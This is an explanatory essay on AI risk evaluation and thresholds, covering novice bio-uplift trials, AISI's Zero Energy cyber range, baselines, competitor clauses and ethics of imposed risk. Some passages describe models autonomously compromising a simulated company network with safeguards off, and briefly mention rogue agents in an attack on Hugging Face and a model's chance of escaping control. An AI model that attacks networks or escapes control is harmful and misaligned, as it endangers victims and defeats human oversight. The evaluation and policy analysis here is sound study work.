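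Even a much larger trial could not settle whether success in the laboratory would lead to harm outside it. The organisers supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial is a poor guide to whether a beginner could carry out an attack. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so a determined person might get more out of the same models. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

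### A company network with no planted way in

A test of hacking ability gave a far clearer result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger defences than the institute's earlier simulations and, unlike them, no planted route for an attacker to find. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without human help.

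GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

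Twelve runs are enough to show that a model usually succeeds. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 68%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of succeeding in all 12. Evaluators can establish an ability with a handful of successes, but showing that a harmful event almost never happens takes an enormous number of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than later models' successes, because it might have succeeded with a bigger budget or better tools.

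Help Net Security reports the many caveats the institute attached to its findings. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff, and one of Windows' own defences was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though the models still had no passwords. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

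Some of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but real networks are often easier targets in other ways. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, thinks Zero Energy may be better defended than many of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

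"Some share" is probably as precise as anyone can be now. A company that limits the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack to one in 1,000 would need to know how many criminals would try, how often its safeguards would stop them, and how quickly the victims would notice. The Zero Energy runs provide none of these figures, but they do make it unreasonable to argue for release on the grounds that the model lacks the ability.

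The choice of test also affects how capable a model appears. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a different set of challenges, including finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. The model might seem limited to someone who saw only the elite results, but unstoppable to someone who saw only Zero Energy. It also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are at best a rough guide to what is hard for an AI.

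Under its framework, OpenAI has to turn such results into a yes or no. It classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from a broad goal alone. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy comes close to the description, but more runs would not settle whether a network with no security staff is "hardened", because someone has to define the word.

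### Value choices inside the tests

Levy and Perl have the authority choose only δ and ε. But the number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level, which they set at 99% in their example without saying who should choose it. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, 4,600 at 99% and 6,900 at 99.9%. Choosing among these levels involves inductive risk. So did the novice trial, where the result for growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of significance when the researchers counted everyone, but met it when they counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

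The range of inputs tested determines whom a certificate protects. If the range covers only standard spelling, a medical chatbot could pass while failing people who write in dialect or make many typos. Widening the range would protect them, but the chatbot might then fail the test, and patients it would have served well would go without it. Engineers can measure how the failure rate changes as the range widens, but they can't determine from that data whether failing a particular group of patients matters enough to delay a release.

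The effort evaluators put in matters just as much in tests of ability. When AISI tested models on an earlier and easier simulated network in April, the models' scores kept rising as their budget grew to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who stopped at a smaller budget would have underestimated the models. The budget should depend partly on what real attackers can afford, which is a question of fact, and partly on which attackers a company ought to guard against, because a test on a criminal's budget will not show what a government could do with the same model.

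Someone also has to decide how much testing to demand of developers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies a principle of European law that forbids regulators to impose a burden out of proportion to its purpose. The paper compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest test points the model towards the flawed code, so a model that fails is probably harmless, but passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The other two tests are more realistic but cost more, so a regulator could start with the cheapest and require the others only if a model does well on it.

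This is a sensible way to save money, but it still requires judgement. Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, conclude that choosing a test that balances information against burden requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". A regulator has to decide how much extra certainty justifies taking another month of a company's time, and the company's customers and the people it might harm will probably disagree about that.

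If nobody has designed a test for a harm, the decision may not take that harm into account. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that early planning determines which impacts an assessment emphasises. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some harms are much easier to test for than others. At the end of a Zero Energy run, the institute can check whether the model recovered the administrator's password data, but no single run would reveal that releasing a model will slightly increase fraud across a country. A company that judges its model only by existing tests will tend to give most weight to the harms that are easiest to test for.

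## Which choices in an AI risk threshold are value judgements?

A regulator might propose that no AI model may add more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Tests could help show whether a model meets that limit. But in choosing the limit, the regulator has already decided to count deaths and not lost jobs, to count them by the year, and to accept whatever risk existed before the model was introduced. Koessler and colleagues set out these choices in 2024, and in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed many of them among the field's open problems.

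### What a limit covers

According to Koessler and colleagues, a threshold has to specify which kinds of harm count, over what period and territory, and through what chain of causes. One of their example rules leaves out workers displaced by AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes them, and would treat a system as intolerable if it could displace so many workers that large groups had no means to live, unless something like a basic income protected them. Economists can estimate how many jobs a model will replace, but whether those losses belong under the same kind of limit as a biological weapon is a value judgement.

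Companies' thresholds commonly cover cyberattacks, although AI harms the victims only indirectly, through a hacker's decision to attack. AI also harms displaced workers indirectly, through an employer's decision to dismiss them, so excluding them while including the hacker's victims requires a different reason. One reason is that hacking is a crime and dismissing staff is usually lawful. Another is that governments have other ways to help the unemployed. Both are reasonable, but they are moral and political reasons, and an engineer has no special authority to judge them.

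The period a threshold covers matters because a 1.2% chance each year comes to about 11% over ten years. A company that replaces its model every few months might want to count only those months. This makes sense if it can withdraw the old model, but much less if it has published the weights. Koessler and colleagues advise making a threshold stricter if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of harm. A threshold that covers only one kind of harm should be stricter to leave room for dangers the company has not examined.

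Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country may be able to withstand damage to its infrastructure that would be a catastrophe elsewhere. A limit on attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage therefore protects rich countries better than poor ones, since an attack could cripple a small city in a poor country while causing less damage than that.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Most AI companies now look at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. This is often sensible. If criminals can already find instructions for a scam online, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which add minimal risk if they only reproduce abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, because evaluators can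 compare two models without knowing how often catastrophes happen.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is harder. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples: what people can do unaided, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline and estimates the risk there from historical records and expert advice. That works for cyberattacks, which have a long history, but it does not work in the same way for a loss of control over AI, which could not happen in a world without AI.

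A baseline that moves with the market can hide a large rise in total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1.0%, and a regulator allows each new model to add up to 0.5 percentage points to the risk from everything already on the market. Ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 0.4 points. Every model passes, and the chance of an attack rises to 5.0%. If the regulator had kept the original 1.0% as the baseline, the second model would have failed, because the first two together add 0.8 points.

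*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes this danger and finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use. Williams and colleagues call the danger a "boiling frog" dynamic, because every step looks small to the company taking it.

Some companies go further and let a competitor's behaviour affect their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the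 adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) confirms that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis of the company's approach.

The argument for such a clause is that an expensive filter on OpenAI's model may protect nobody if a terrorist can already use a rival's unprotected one. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know this. It would have to measure a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and it already struggles to measure its own. For the filter to protect nobody, the terrorist would also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

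The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that makes the same mistake equally often exposes more people to that advice. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

Under Meta's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would meet this condition. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause disease. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

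A similar problem arises if companies include models they expect their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, and require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces the old one, so the total danger stays the same or falls. A new AI model is used alongside existing models, so it can add to the total danger even if it is no more dangerous than they are.

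Reporting total risk as well as marginal risk would at least make a gradual rise visible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now promises to publish an assessment of both every three to six months. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause about competitors, and its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to them. Even with these reports, a company that sees the total rising can do little about the part its rivals cause.

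A comparison between an open-weight model and earlier models can be accurate on the day of release and later go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with strong reasoning abilities. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's safeguards, and users can weaken those safeguards by training the model further. Raman and colleagues therefore reject any policy of judging each open model against the last one, which they call a slippery slope.

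### One release under four rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the decision depends on the rule. Without a certain model, the annual chance of a terrorist attack that kills 10,000 people is 1.0%. Evaluators' best estimate is that releasing the model would raise this to 1.2%, and their high estimate is 2.5%. They also expect doctors to use the model to save 100 lives a year.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
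|---|---|---|
| Expected value: release if the model saves more lives than it costs on average | 0.2% × 10,000 = 20 deaths, against 100 lives saved | Release |
| Total risk may not exceed 1% | 1.2% is above 1% | Withhold |
| Added risk may not exceed 0.5 points | 1.2% − 1.0% = 0.2 points | Release |
| Expected value, using the high estimate | 1.5% × 10,000 = 150 deaths, against 100 lives saved | Withhold |

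Four officials who each held one of these rules would split evenly.

Under the expected value rule, a 0.2% chance of 10,000 deaths is exactly as bad as 20 certain deaths. Many people would disagree, because a single attack that killed 10,000 people could also destroy a city's hospitals or start a war. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes risk budgets for AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period. An official who adopts that definition has made the value judgement that harm should be averaged in this way, before anyone discusses a limit.

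The cap on total risk would block any model that added to the chance of an attack at all, even one that saved a million lives, because that chance is already 1.0%. It would also make the newest company responsible for risks that others created. A cap on added risk avoids both problems but again requires choosing a baseline. Suppose 0.4 points of the original 1.0% come from AI models already on the market. The chance after the release would then be 0.6 points higher than in a world without those models, which is over the 0.5-point cap.

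The baseline should apply to benefits too. If existing models could already save 90 of the 100 patients, the release would save only ten more and cause 20 deaths. A company that excuses its risks because rivals' models pose them anyway should also subtract the benefits that those models already provide.

### Benefits, safeguards and uncertainty

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards, and how to act when estimates are uncertain. The invented case can illustrate all three.

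Imagine a filter that would halve the added risk, to 0.1 points, but would also block some doctors and so reduce the number of lives saved to 70. Let w be the weight that an official gives to a death in a mass attack compared with an ordinary death. Releasing the model without the filter is worth 100 − 20w, and releasing it with the filter is worth 70 − 10w. The filter is the better choice when

70 − 10w > 100 − 20w, which gives w > 3.

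Even with the filter, the release does more harm than good if w is above 7. An official who gives the two kinds of death similar weight would leave the filter off. One who thinks a death in a mass attack is five times as bad would release the model only with the filter, and one who thinks it is ten times as bad would withhold the model. No test of the filter could show which weight is right. But officials do not need to agree on an exact weight, since anyone who puts it between 3 and 7 would make the same decision.

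This calculation counts only lives. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably in most of them. Someone still has to decide what counts as tolerable and how much weight to give the futures where the option fails.

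If the chance of an attack is 2.0%, deploying the model is expected to cause as many deaths as it prevents. That chance is uncertain. The best estimate is below 2.0% and the high estimate is above it, so the expected value rule permits deployment under the best estimate and forbids it under the high one. Choosing between the estimates involves inductive risk, because relying on either can lead to deaths. An official who prefers the high estimate also has to decide how high it should be. A figure with a one in 20 chance of being too low is much less cautious than one with a one in 1,000 chance.

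The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, including the chance that tests miss some of a model's abilities or that users switch off its protections. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often lack this margin.

### Risks that no benefit can justify

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model, if not adequately reduced, would be "intolerable". Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their recommendations partly to help companies and governments keep that promise.

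They define intolerable risks broadly, to include economic losses, inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" as well as severe threats to people's safety and rights. Their list has eight categories, which range from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The definition contains several value judgements. For example, people disagree about which changes in social norms are unwelcome, and the next generation may welcome a change that this one fears.

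Because estimates of risk are so uncertain, Raman and colleagues want thresholds with a margin of safety, so that developers act when a model increases a risk substantially, before the increase becomes severe. For an open-weight model, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They oppose treating every detectable increase as intolerable, partly because that would discourage companies from looking for small increases. If the range of an estimate overlaps the threshold, they recommend a larger test. In the invented case, the decision would wait until evaluators had narrowed the gap between 1.2% and 2.5%.

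Their most demanding principle is that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. They consider benefits only when the risk is below that level, and they ask regulators for guidance on how to weigh those benefits. This protects the public from a company that always finds a benefit large enough to justify the danger.

The principle does not remove the need to weigh benefits. If a 1.2% chance of 10,000 deaths is intolerable, the benefit to the 100 patients does not count at all, but if the risk is slightly less than intolerable, that benefit may determine the decision. Whoever decides what is intolerable will probably have the patients in mind. Raman and colleagues leave the numbers to others, writing x% or y% in some of their sample thresholds. Their threshold for job losses also depends on whether a government provides something like a basic income, so the same model could be tolerable in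 one country and intolerable in another.

### Harms outside the usual list

A more basic objection is that talking about "AI risk" at all favours some harms over others. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that what companies present as objective risk results from people's choices about what to name, measure and address. If people think of risk as something inside a model, they will look to AI companies and technical experts to fix it, and pay less attention to rights, accountability and compensation. Domino and Weedon think this happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when early accounts concentrated on rogue agents and gave less coverage to the people who had designed the exercise and the weaknesses in how companies govern such work.

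Industry practice gives their argument some support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that companies' frameworks cover only selected risks and are especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" beyond that of existing tools. Discrimination in hiring may not meet that criterion because employers discriminated long before AI, even if one model now screens millions of applicants. The choice of baseline can therefore exclude a harm from a framework before anyone estimates it.

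A short list can be practical because evaluators have limited time, and an attack that kills thousands may deserve their attention first. But social harms can also be treated as risks. Raman and colleagues' first draft covered only risks from malicious use. After workshops with people from universities, industry, government and civil society, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination. This suggests that the list depends partly on who is consulted.

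Domino and Weedon's objection is strongest for harms to people's rights. Ziosi and colleagues report serious doubts about whether anyone can express such harms in terms of likelihood and severity. For example, a law against refusing loans because of race does not permit a bank to refuse even one customer in a million for that reason. Lawmakers may do better to keep such prohibitions separate from risk thresholds, so that a low overall risk score cannot excuse breaking them.

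### Facts and values at each step

The table lists the factual questions and the value questions at each step of a deployment decision. The last column shows where the two are hard to separate.

| Step | Question of fact | Question of value | Where they mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the harms | What could the model do, and to whom? | Which harms deserve a limit? | People look hardest for harms that already worry them |
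| Set the scope | How far do the effects spread, and how long do they last? | Do late, distant or indirect harms count? | Deciding what "caused" a harm |
| Choose a baseline | What can people do without the model? | Which existing risks may a company take as given? | Judging whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" |
| Estimate likelihood | How often would an attack succeed? | How much evidence is enough? | Choices inside the tests |
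| Estimate severity | How many people would die or lose money? | Is one disaster worse than many accidents with the same toll? | Putting deaths and dollars on one scale |
| Weigh benefits | How many people would the model help? | How much benefit justifies how much harm? | Deciding which hoped-for benefits are certain enough to count |
| Add safeguards | How much risk would a filter remove, and at what cost? | How much cost is too much? | Deciding what is "practicable" |
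| Allow for uncertainty | How wide is the range of estimates? | Should officials use the best estimate or a high one? | Deciding how high the high estimate should be |
| Combine the harms | Does one harm make another more likely? | Can a low risk of one harm make up for a high risk of another? | Choosing weights for a total score |

Words such as "comparable" and "practicable" need care because they involve value judgements but sound like technical findings. An engineer can describe two companies' filters, but calling the filters comparable means deciding which differences matter.

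Companies have done little about the last step. Other industries sometimes accept an increase in one risk if the operator reduces another by at least as much. AI companies mostly judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model. An official who allows such trades could release a model that makes biological attacks more likely on the grounds that it also makes roads safer.

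### Are these choices arbitrary?

Even when a choice is a value judgement, some answers are better than others, though the exact position of a line is often somewhat arbitrary. A country with a voting age of 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but nobody could make a good case for 4 or 60. Similarly, an official may be unable to explain why a cap on added risk should be 0.5 points instead of 0.4, but still have excellent reasons for rejecting a cap of 20.

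People can also check value judgements for consistency. An official who withholds the model in the invented case because they judge a death in a mass attack to be ten times as bad as any other should apply the same weight to the next model, and to a laboratory that wants to study a dangerous virus, unless the cases differ in a relevant way. Koessler and colleagues list consistent treatment of different risks as an advantage of thresholds. To achieve it, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose in *Risk Tiers* to sort AI systems into categories by expected harm and fix the response to each category in advance, so that a company could not treat a favourite product more leniently.

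At present, outsiders can rarely check whether a company is consistent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define their risk tolerance in terms that others can verify, and all scored below 25%.

Many value judgements also depend on factual beliefs that may be wrong. Someone may leave displaced workers out of a threshold because they believe the welfare system will look after them, and economists can investigate whether it does. A company may relax a safeguard because it believes criminals would just switch to a rival's model, and investigators can find out whether they do. If the belief turns out to be false, whoever relied on it has to find another reason or change the rule.

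Better evidence can help too. Suppose further tests in the invented case lowered the high estimate from 2.5% to 1.4% and left the best estimate at 1.2%. Even on the high estimate, the model would then be expected to cause 40 deaths and save 100 lives, and three of the four officials would release it. The fourth would still refuse because the total risk was above 1%, and the others could ask why that limit should block a model that prevents more deaths than it causes even on a cautious estimate.

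## What changes when the people harmed do not benefit?

An official who follows the expected value rule weighs the deaths a model causes against the lives it saves, regardless of whose they are. In the invented case, the people who die in the attack and the patients whose doctors use the model are mostly different people. A release can do more good than harm in total even if nearly all of the good goes to one group and nearly all of the harm to another.

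### Eight billion people under one limit

Imagine an AI system that exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one in 10 million chance of death every year, perhaps by making attacks on hospitals and power grids slightly more common. Suppose the limit is one in a million per person a year, the level below which British nuclear regulators call a risk "broadly acceptable". The system passes because its risk is a tenth of the limit, but it still causes about 800 deaths a year. If 1 billion people use the system and the other 7 billion do not, about 700 of the dead are non-users.

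Now suppose that the system also saves 2,000 of its users each year by warning them early of an illness.

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Deaths caused | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Lives saved | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Net effect | 1,900 saved | 700 lost | 1,200 saved |

An official who looks only at the right-hand column will see 1,200 lives saved. For each user, the system is 20 times as likely to prevent death as to cause it. The other 7 billion people are non-beneficiaries, meaning that they bear a risk but gain little or nothing from the activity that causes it.

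A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people face the risk. In a town of 80,000, the same individual risk would mean one death in 125 years. A limit on societal risk, the risk to a whole population, would account for the number of people exposed, but not for the fact that seven in eight of the dead had never used the system.

An average can also hide unequal burdens among the non-users. If half of the 700 deaths occur among 70 million people whose hospitals run old software, those people face a risk of one in 200,000, five times the limit. In *Risk assessment* (1998), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette says ethicists should examine how fair the distribution of risk assumed in an assessment is, and whether the assessment's method takes account of free informed consent and due process.

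### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest defence of the system is that users' lives matter as much as anyone else's. Withholding it would spare 800 people but let 2,000 others die, and whoever withholds it owes those 2,000 an explanation.

This is a strong argument, but judging risks only by the total expected harm leads to conclusions that many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first option results in 0.9 expected deaths and the second in 1, so anyone who goes only by the total must choose to expose the one person.

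Economists often add up money instead of lives. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* explains that welfare economics measures a programme's benefit as the total that everyone affected would pay for it. The Kaldor-Hicks test uses such totals to judge changes that make some people worse off. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually compensate them.

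Suppose each of the billion users values the system at $20 a year, after allowing for their own risk, and each of the seven billion non-users would accept the risk for $1. The users gain $20 billion and the non-users lose $7 billion, so the system passes a test that compares total gains with total losses. If every user paid $7, every non-user would receive $1 and every user would still be $13 better off, but the system passes the test even if nobody pays.

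Defenders of the test reply that someone who loses from one decision will gain from another, and that governments can use taxes and benefits to help people who repeatedly lose. This reply is reasonable within a country that has a working welfare state. It is much less convincing if the users live mostly in rich countries and the non-users in poor ones, whose governments cannot tax the users.

Measuring harm by the payment people would accept for bearing a risk also makes it cheaper to endanger the poor. Someone living on $2 a day might accept the risk for one cent, because a cent matters more to them. If all the non-users did so, the same number of deaths among them would count as a loss of $70 million instead of $7 billion.

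### Consent and compensation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick started from people's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a boundary around each person and asked when others may cross it. They may always cross it with that person's consent. A patient can agree to let an AI system read her scans, but nobody can ask 7 billion people whether they accept a slightly higher chance of a cyberattack.

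Requiring everyone's consent would also stop most of ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any resident could then forbid everyone else to drive in her town. Nozick doubted that a rights theorist could justify exempting very small risks to avoid this problem. Stealing a pin violates someone's rights although the harm is trivial, so it is hard to see why a trivial probability of harm should be exempt.

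Another possibility is to let people cross a boundary without consent if they pay compensation. Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened, which is $1 in the example. He objected that this gives the whole gain from the exchange to the person who crosses the boundary, and he saw no reason why the price should always be the lowest the victims would accept. If the non-users could bargain as a group, they might get up to $2.86 each, which would leave the users with no gain.

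Compensation also fails to deter people who expect to escape notice. Let p be the chance of getting caught, G the gain from the act, and L everything an offender pays if caught, including compensation and the costs of a trial. In Nozick's analysis, the prospects for deterrence look dim when

p × L < (1 − p) × G.

If a company saves $1 million by leaving out a filter but loses a net $4 million if anyone traces the harm to it, it breaks even on average when the probability of being traced, p, is 1/5. If p is lower, the company can expect to profit from leaving out the filter. When a harm is hard to trace, p may be far below 1/5.

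Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his argument that a community may forbid people to use force to enforce their own rights, because this endangers their neighbours, but must compensate the people it restricts. By the same reasoning, a public that blocked the AI system to protect non-users might owe something to the users who lose its medical warnings.

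### Fair exchanges of risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, tries to preserve a right not to face risks from other people's actions without making action impossible. He holds that everyone has this right, but that others may override it in some cases. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and each accepts the danger in return for being free to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. Hansson considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

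This explains why a person may lose from one practice without having grounds for complaint. A rancher who loses calves to wolves may gain from other laws that burden his neighbours.

It is hard to decide how wide a range of risks and benefits to consider. The AI company can argue that non-users have already received their share of the benefits, because modern technology has greatly lengthened most people's lives, including theirs. A critic can reply that non-users get nothing from this particular product. If the company's argument were good enough, almost any new danger would be acceptable, because the good done by vaccines and clean water would outweigh it many times over.

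One way to stop this is to ask whether the larger system would serve non-users just as well without the new risk. If it would, they gain nothing from the AI system in exchange for the risk. This test would be too strict if applied to every small practice, since almost everything people do endangers somebody who gains nothing from it. A regulator could instead apply it to AI systems as a group. If the group fails the test, companies could offer non-users something in return, such as free access or a compensation fund.

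### Before the event or after it

Contractualists refuse to add up different people's gains and losses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists decide what is reasonable by comparing individuals one at a time. Someone who would die under a principle has a stronger complaint than someone who would get a headache without it, even if a million people would get headaches.

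Contractualists disagree about risk because a person's complaint looks much smaller before the event than after it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the disagreement with a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path and loses an arm to debris falling from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel. Each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be injured.

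Johann Frick and other "ex ante" contractualists judge a practice by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, Jeb can complain only about a one in a million chance of injury, and a passenger would lose much more if nobody could fly. "Ex post" contractualists reply that somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, and that this person's complaint should count in full even though nobody knows yet who it will be. A ban would not harm any passenger as much as losing an arm, so ex post contractualists would forbid flying unless the victims receive enough compensation.

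In the eight-billion example, an ex ante contractualist would probably allow the system, because each non-user's complaint is only a one in 10 million chance of death a year. The verdict would be the same for seven non-users as for 7 billion. This indifference to numbers can have the odd result of favouring the option that saves fewer lives. Suppose a company can afford only one safeguard, and must choose between protecting 1,000 people who each face a 1% chance of death and 7 billion who each face a one in 10 million chance. Protecting the thousand saves ten lives and protecting the billions saves 700, but each of the thousand has by far the stronger complaint beforehand. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) examines this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions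 in many such cases but perhaps cannot fit all.

For an ex post contractualist, the answer depends on what the users gain. If the system saves 2,000 lives, there are deaths on both sides, and Endörfer would let the larger number break the tie, though some contractualists would not. If it only saves each user an hour's work a day, no user has a complaint as strong as that of someone who dies, so the system should not be deployed, however many hours it saves in total. Endörfer accepts that his view is demanding. He suggests that planes should perhaps not fly over the homes of people too poor to use them, unless victims can receive compensation.

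Endörfer does not want to ban every remote risk. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people faces a chance of roughly 1/n of suffering it. For 7 billion non-users, that is one in 7 billion, 7,000 times stricter than the regulator's limit of one in a million. He also describes the threshold as a probability near one that at least one person suffers the harm, but at exactly 1/n that probability is only about 63%. Contractualists still have to decide how close to one it must be. For it to reach 99%, each person's risk would have to be 4.6 times as high.

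Endörfer's main argument against the ex ante view concerns compensation. Paying $500,000 to each person injured by debris has the same expected value to Jeb as paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance. Someone who judges only by prospects has no reason to prefer paying the injured, and would have to prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. Endörfer thinks it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he received earlier was his compensation.

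One reply is that people dislike risk and would pay for insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would make up for this dislike too. Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer answers that if this duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's loss, ex post contractualists could also allow flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. He adds that if the duty only covers a ride to hospital, the treatment of Jeb is still callous.

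Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, also concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes a third view, which discounts a complaint for objective chance but not for mere ignorance. This distinction matters for software such as a medical AI that always fails for people with a certain rare gene. Failure is already certain for the carriers, and each patient's risk may look tiny only because nobody knows who carries the gene.

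Contractualists in both camps agree that a risky practice is better with compensation than without it. But money cannot compensate someone who has died, so the 700 deaths remain as hard a case as before.

### Chosen risks and imposed risks

Neither Jeb nor the 7 billion non-users chose their risk. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and on commercial nuclear power, tried to measure how much choice matters. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers by trial and error. If so, accident records should show how much risk people will accept.

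Starr estimated the risk of death from various activities and what each was worth to the people who took part. He plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The curves differed in risk by a factor of about 1,000, and he inferred that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly that many times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly as the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times as dangerous.

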